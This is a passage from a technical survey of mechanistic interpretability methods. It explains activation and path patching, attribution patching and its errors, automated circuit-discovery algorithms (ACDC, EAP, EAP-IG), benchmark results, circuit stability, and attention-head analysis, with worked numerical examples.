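Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones affect the answer. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching the heads one at a time takes 144 runs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving on to heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. Even this takes a lot of compute on large models, so researchers often estimate the results from gradients instead.

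Ablation damages everything a component does, whereas patching affects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that track the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds those that select which fact to recall. Patching can therefore miss a component that is essential to the answer if it does the same thing for both prompts.

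### Origins in mediation analysis

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output.

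Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through a particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". They called the resulting change the indirect effect. They measured the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron, by changing the word while holding the neuron at its old value.

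They also applied the method to attention heads, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the ten only had to match the net effect of all 144.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "This is an elm" implies "this is a tree", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. A simple algorithm for this task stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if "not" is present. If BERT does this, swapping in the stored relation from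 another example should flip the answer exactly when the two relations differ.

The researchers picked one promising location in BERT and tried the swap there for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. They found four groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. The largest had 98 examples. A group of more than 20 would almost never arise by chance, so BERT seems to store the relation there for some examples. But 98 is less than 4% of the dataset, and the researchers couldn't tell whether BERT handles the rest differently or stores the relation elsewhere.

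Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed this into a general method, which they explain with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain vector holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the researcher replaces the vector with its value from the input (4, 5, 6), the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A probe could find the sum in a vector that the network never uses, but replacing that vector would leave the output at 6.

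### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

The best-known early use of patching is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle." They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, rather than writing a second prompt. They then restored one clean activation at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing.

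Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the prompt helped a lot in late layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from that position. Restoring it at the last token of the subject also helped a lot in the middle layers, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15.

When Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring the stream in early layers lost its effect when they held the MLP layers at that token to their corrupted values, so the early layers had been acting through the MLP layers. They concluded that middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Researchers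 disagree about whether tracing a fact also shows where to edit it.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the peak in the middle layers depends partly on how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues had restored several neighboring MLP layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored them one at a time, the peak was fairly weak. Restoring three, five or ten layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something jointly that none of them does alone, or restoring several may keep corrupted information from getting back in between them. In either case, the result applies only to the layers as a group.

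### Swapped words or added noise

The result also depends on using noise to corrupt the prompts. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, but swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, depending on how many layers they restored.

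They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that real text never produces, and that some components then stop working normally. Their evidence comes from indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three heads near the output copy the right name, and on normal sentences they gave it 58% of their attention on average. When a name was swapped, they still worked but attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that influence where they attend recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

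Results with noise can also depend on how strong the noise is. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still give the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, though they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. Noise has the practical advantage of not requiring a second subject with the same number of tokens.

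The results of a swap depend on which word one changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected at most one of the three heads that copy the name. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

### Logit difference or probability

Researchers also have to choose how to measure the output. Probability is poor at detecting components that push against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the name task. After a swap, the right name has an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most three percentage points. One of the two lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to stand out from the other heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer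 dropped to 0.05% and neither harmful head showed up, but the logit difference revealed both.

Accuracy is an even cruder measure. If ten components each contribute a tenth of what it takes to change the answer, accuracy attributes the whole effect to whichever one happens to complete the change.

Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it can also mislead. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer the higher score, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial repair. In the review example, a patch that gave "good" and "bad" equal scores would raise the logit difference from −1 to 0, a recovery of 0.25, even if it restored no information about the acting. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the scores of the two answers separately.

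### Restoring and corrupting give different answers

The patches described so far mostly copy clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones disrupt the answer. The two methods can give different results, and either one can miss parts of the mechanism.

Suppose two heads, A and B, each have a value of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In one model, either head is enough to produce the right answer, and the logit difference is −1 + 4 × max(A, B). In another, the answer requires both, and the logit difference is −1 + 4 × A × B. Both models give 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. Patching head A alone gives:

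| Model | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | −1 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Both heads are needed | −1 → −1 | 3 → −1 |

A researcher who only corrupted heads would conclude that A plays no part in the first model, and one who only restored heads would conclude that A plays no part in the second. Corrupting tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while restoring tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

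Components that act in sequence cause a similar problem. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean value already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone has no effect, since the word "Peace" is still missing, even though corrupting either component stops the model from producing "Prize".

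The same limitation applies to causal tracing. The clean residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers added at that token, so restoring it can't show which of those layers' contributions produced the answer. Meng and colleagues needed the separate tests on MLP and attention outputs to find that out.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching changes it for only one of them, so researchers can test a single connection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 small solves the name task.

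Suppose an early head A outputs 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, a later head B outputs 1.5 times what it receives from A, and the logit difference is the sum of the two outputs. In the clean run, the logit difference is 2 + 3 = 5. Corrupting A's output everywhere lowers it to 0, which shows that A matters but not how. Corrupting only the direct connection from A to the final output leaves B's 3, and corrupting only what B receives from A leaves A's 2. So A contributes 2 directly and 3 through B. If A affected the answer only through B, corrupting the direct connection would change nothing. In a real model, the separate effects may not add up to the total, because the components are not linear.

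Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They corrupted each head's direct connection to the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and repeated the process. They counted a connection as direct even if it ran through MLP layers, but not if it ran through another attention head.

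Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this from one connection to any set of routes from input to output. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their result to the stream computes

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. To test whether a path matters, the researcher feeds a different input into that path's copy of $x$ and leaves the other three unchanged. Each added attention or MLP layer doubles the number of paths. A 12-layer transformer has 24 such layers, so it has $2^{24}$ paths, almost 17 million, even without separating heads and token positions.

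This makes it possible to score a whole explanation by keeping the paths it includes, corrupting the rest, and measuring how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text, for example by completing "N" with "athan" if "Nathan" appeared earlier. In that account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account explained 28% of what the induction heads did. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that mostly attend to the current position raised this to 49%.

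### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues also found heads that don't normally copy the name but start doing so when the usual ones are knocked out. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how models recall facts and found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages backups.

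Compensation makes important components look unimportant when they are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda quote a figure from this work, in which later layers make up about 0.7 of the lost effect. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference and later layers make up 1.4 of that when it is removed, logit attribution would put its contribution at 2 and ablation at 0.6. Both numbers are correct, because logit attribution measures what the head writes, while ablation measures what the model loses without it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the remaining effect is usually still large enough to see.

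Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads in models of various families and sizes, using general text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair was common, but it usually restored only part of a head's effect. The amount restored varied greatly between prompts and was sometimes more than the original effect.

Some of this self-repair needs no backup component, because removing a head can lower the normalisation divisor, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Some also comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. Janiak and colleagues' six erasing heads behaved much like this when they had nothing to erase. "Repair" is a misleading word for some of these cases, because nothing has to detect the damage. It is still unclear why models also have backup heads.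 One speculation is that each layer slightly improves the prediction, so later layers automatically correct some earlier errors.

### Patching a direction can wake a dormant pathway

A whole head or layer carries many kinds of information, so researchers often want to patch only the direction that represents one concept. If $h$ is the current activation, $h'$ the activation from the other run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patch is

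$$h \leftarrow h + \big(v \cdot (h' - h)\big)\,v$$

This changes only the activation's component along $v$. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

For example, a network might have three hidden units that take the values $(x, 0, x)$ when given an input $x$, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output then equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit tracks the input but does not affect the output. The second unit is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

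Now take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units and leaves out the third, the one the network uses. Patching along $v$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the third unit's value. Instead, the patch used the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the dormant second unit. Copying the entire activation couldn't do this, because the second unit is zero in both runs.

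To check for this, the researcher drops the part of the direction that later weights ignore and patches only the rest. In the example, that leaves the second unit, which has the same value in both runs, so the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the name task and in factual recall. In the name task, they also found a direction that passed the check, in a place where earlier circuit analysis had already suggested the information would be.

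In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it could include explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and want to keep. They also argued that the illusions reported in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

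The reply concerns how often the problem occurs and what to call it, but the arithmetic of the three-unit network still holds. The risk is probably greatest when an optimizer searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the direction it finds can act through a dormant pathway as easily as through a working one.

### Where a signal matters and where the weights produce it

Even a patch that passes all these checks shows only where information matters during a run. A head will score highly even if its weights only relay a signal from an earlier layer. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights instead of activations to try to separate the parts of the model that produce a signal from those that only relay it.

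Their method gives the same input to a base model and a version of it trained further, in their case to follow instructions. Copying a component's activation from the further-trained model into the base model shows whether the signal it carries matters at that point. Copying only the component's weights shows whether those weights help produce the signal. For a head that only relays a signal, the first test should succeed and the second should fail, because the base model has no signal for the head to pass on.

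Sun and colleagues measure success by how closely an internal state of the base model aligns with a direction associated with following instructions. By that measure, early-layer components were the most likely sources of the instruction-following signal. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into output. Activation patching alone could have credited the middle heads with an ability that begins elsewhere.

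The method can find only what the extra training changed. If the base model already had part of the ability, the weights responsible would be nearly the same in both models, and copying them across would have no effect.

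## Faster approximations and automatic circuit search

Patching the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time is manageable, but the model has 32,491 connections between components. There are so many because every component can read from every earlier one and each head has three inputs. Testing every connection on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Researchers therefore estimate most patching results from gradients and use algorithms to search for the circuit.

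### Attribution patching

Let $M$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference, and suppose a patch changes an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$. A Taylor expansion writes the resulting change in $M$ as a series:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta \;+\; \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ gives how fast $M$ changes with each number in the activation. $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient times the change in activation, as if $M$ were linear.

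This takes little compute because one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for all activations at once. Together with one forward pass on each prompt, it gives an estimate for every component or connection in the model.

For example, if $M(a) = a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2, $M$ rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the change is 2 × 1 = 2, which is 1 too low. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which corrects the error.

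The estimate can also miss an effect completely. If $M(a) = \max(0, a)$ and $a$ moves from −1 to 2, $M$ rises by 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant. One occurs when the old and new activations lie in regions where the network responds differently, as in this example. The other occurs when estimated effects cancel. If a component's estimated effects are +5 by one route and −5 by another, the estimated total is zero, even if the second effect is really −3 and the true total is +2.

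### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the main source of error in attribution patching is the network downstream of the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature through the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own non-linear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

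To flag suspect estimates, they compare the second-order term with the estimate itself:

$$\text{reliability score} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

In the $a^2$ example, this is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, so the missing term is half as large as the estimate. Despite the name, a high score is bad. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

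The simplest correction adds the second-order term. This can overshoot when the change in activation is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one. On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most important components was 19.8% with plain attribution patching, 8.4% with a one-step correction and 3.5% with five steps. On factual recall, five steps reduced the same model's error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error on the name task, while five steps lowered it slightly.

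Such errors can change which components end up in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

The correction must be calculated separately for each component, so it loses much of the speed of attribution patching. The reliability score requires the same second-order term, so it mainly saves work on the multi-step version. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead patch a few components exactly, learn how the estimates tend to go wrong, and use this to correct the remaining estimates.

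### ACDC: removing connections one at a time

The three best-known search algorithms all take a model divided into components and connections ("edges"), pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a measure of the output. Each returns the edges it keeps.

| Algorithm | How it judges a connection | Cut-off set by the researcher | Cost per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Corrupts it and runs the model | Largest acceptable change per removal | About one run per connection tested |
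| EAP | Uses the gradient on the clean prompt | Number of connections to keep | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over blends of the two prompts | Number of connections to keep | About five times that of EAP, with five blends |

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works backwards from the output:

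1. Start with the whole model as the circuit.
2. Take the component nearest the output and choose one of its incoming connections.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts, but give that connection, and any already removed, the values they have on the corrupted prompts.
4. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise keep it.
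6. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then for each earlier component.

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.10. If removing a connection raises the divergence to 0.12, ACDC removes it. If removing the next one would raise it to 0.20, ACDC keeps that connection because the increase of 0.08 is above the threshold. A lower threshold therefore gives a larger circuit. Many small increases can still add up, since each test compares the circuit only with its previous version. The order of the tests can also matter, because if either of two connections is enough for the answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

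Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding heads that make the right answer less likely. In the name task, it missed them when it used the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only when the threshold was very small.

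ACDC's results also depended heavily on the choice of corruption. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Even after a perfect search, researchers still have to work out what each component does.

### EAP and EAP-IG: scoring all connections at once

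Edge attribution patching, or EAP, applies the gradient estimate to connections. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the output measure. The algorithm averages the scores over all the prompt pairs, ranks the connections by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. KL divergence from the clean run can't serve as $L$, because it is at its minimum there and every gradient is zero.

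Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which other researchers had identified circuits by hand. EAP recovered the published circuits better on two of them, using a small fraction of the computation, even though its estimates of individual effects could be inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in exact patching effects, and typically overestimated them by a factor of about two. A search can still work with poor estimates if it ranks the right connections near the top. The published circuits were also an imperfect standard. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP to reduce the number of candidate connections and then running ACDC on those that remain.

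Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat gradients by measuring them at several points between the two prompts. Their EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients) blends the prompts' embeddings, $x$ for the clean one and $x'$ for the corrupted one, and averages the gradients over $m$ blends:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

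Suppose $a$ in the earlier example is itself the input, with a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of 2. With five blends, the gradients are 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.4 and 2. They average 2.8, so the estimate is 2.8, much closer to the true change of 3.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and the difference was clearest when the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. On that task, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because many of the chosen heads had no incoming connections and had to be dropped. But on the name task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching scores soon passed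 0.8.

EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer to the exact effects than EAP's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important connections more accurately.

### Results on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with four kinds of task: the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Since any single circuit size would be arbitrary, they measure faithfulness $f$ at sizes $k$ from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results in two ways:

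$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD penalizes any difference from the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be 1.5 and its CMD would be 0.5. A perfect copy of the full model would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so the method would do better than the copy on CPR but worse on CMD.

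The CMD scores below are a selection, and lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, though plain EAP sometimes beat it. ACDC was not among the baselines.

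Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate it. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection separately, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) gives a simple case in which one component affects the output only through a second. Patching either one changes the output by the same amount, so adding the two scores counts a single effect twice.

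Newer methods have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods' scores gave a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team improved several CMD scores, partly by dropping connections whose effect changed sign across resampled prompts. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings they completed.

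The choice of measure can still reverse a ranking. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two newer methods, JuntaLearner and MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored above the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92 for MAttr, where lower is better. EAP-IG remains a common starting point, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends it as the default.

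None of these scores shows whether a method found the right circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers can check a method's accuracy only on small transformers built or trained to contain a known circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports 16 such cases, in which about three quarters of EAP-IG's errors were missed connections and the rest were connections it wrongly included.

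### How much the circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether repeated searches find the same circuit. Part of the variation comes from the model itself, since even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

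They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index was higher, about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

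Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the task of completing a range of years, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they averaged scores and how they corrupted activations gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so there was little reason to prefer either for its faithfulness.

Some of these comparisons exaggerate the problem. The two circuits had 28 and 10 connections, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if one had contained the other. On the name task, the circuits from different settings had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are weak evidence about circuits that work. Méloux and colleagues also note that their measure treats all connections as equally important, so a stable core could exist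 even though other connections change.

Larger circuits have been more consistent in some later work. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used EAP-IG to find the circuits that four models use to select a living agent or an inanimate cause to complete a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the". Across three samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. But all the prompts followed one template, and the circuits transferred only partly to related tasks.

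Different algorithms agree less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two attribution methods on two models and ten tasks. The methods' top 200 connections had an average overlap of 0.42, far above chance, and the components involved had an overlap of 0.54.

Overlap also does not reliably show whether two circuits perform the same function. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a word's category with one for naming a capital's country. The two circuits' components had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

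Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how a circuit changes across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. They also recommend varying the settings and the strength of the corruption, because a circuit can be stable under resampling and still depend on those choices.

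## Attention analysis: where the model looks and what it copies

Once a search has found a circuit, attention patterns are an obvious place to start working out what its heads do. An attention pattern plots the share of attention a head gives to each token in a text. It shows which positions the head reads from, but not what the head copies from them.

### One attention head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the residual stream vector $x$ at each position into shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

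$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Roughly, the query at the current position $i$ encodes what to search for, the key at position $j$ encodes what that position offers as a match, and the value is what the head copies if it attends there. In GPT-2 small, each of these vectors has 64 numbers. The head then does the following at position $i$:

1. It multiplies the query with the key of each position up to and including $i$, which gives one score per position. Most models also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length.
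2. It applies softmax to the scores, which turns them into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1.
3. It averages the values using those weights.
4. It multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

Suppose a head at the last word of "superb film was" has queries, keys and values of one number each. The query is the first number in the stream, and the key and value are both the second. The query at "was" is then 3.

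| Token | Stream | Key | Score | Attention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 91% | 1 |
| film | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.5% | 0 |
| was | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.5% | 0 |

The average value is 0.91. If $W_O$ multiplies it by (2, 0), the head adds (1.82, 0) to the stream at "was". If the readout direction for "good" over "bad" is (1, −1), this addition raises the score of "good" relative to "bad".

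### The query-key part and the output-value part

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps. The four matrices affect the result only through two products:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The query-key product, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, decides where the head attends. The output-value product, $W_O W_V$, decides what the head writes when it attends to a position. In the example, they are

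$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix turns the vector for "superb", (0, 1), into (2, 0), and the attention weight of 0.91 scales this to (1.82, 0).

Researchers can study where a head attends separately from what it copies. If they record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, each head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, they can also multiply out the query-key and output-value products into tables covering every pair of tokens. The query-key table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the output-value table shows how much attending to a token raises the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion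 entries, too many to read in full.

Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for summary statistics. A head that copies should raise the logit of the token it attends to, which tends to give the output-value table positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, though they warned that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies.

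The split also predicts some odd mistakes. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". It attends to "keep" in both cases, and the output-value part depends only on the word attended to, so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

### Attention patterns in BERT

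Most early work on attention heads looked only at attention patterns. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT, which reads text in both directions. Some heads followed simple positional patterns. Four gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one.

To test whether heads track grammatical relations, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that takes a word and predicts the other word with the most attention. For each relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the next word".

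| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner (such as "the") to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to a rule-based system's 69%. Some heads therefore track particular relations closely, although nobody trained BERT on grammar. But the table shows only the best of 144 heads for each relation, and for some relations even that head was hardly better than always picking the word a fixed distance away. As with single units, these correlations don't establish that the model uses what the head attends to. A head may attend from an object to its verb without BERT using the verb.

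### Attention sinks

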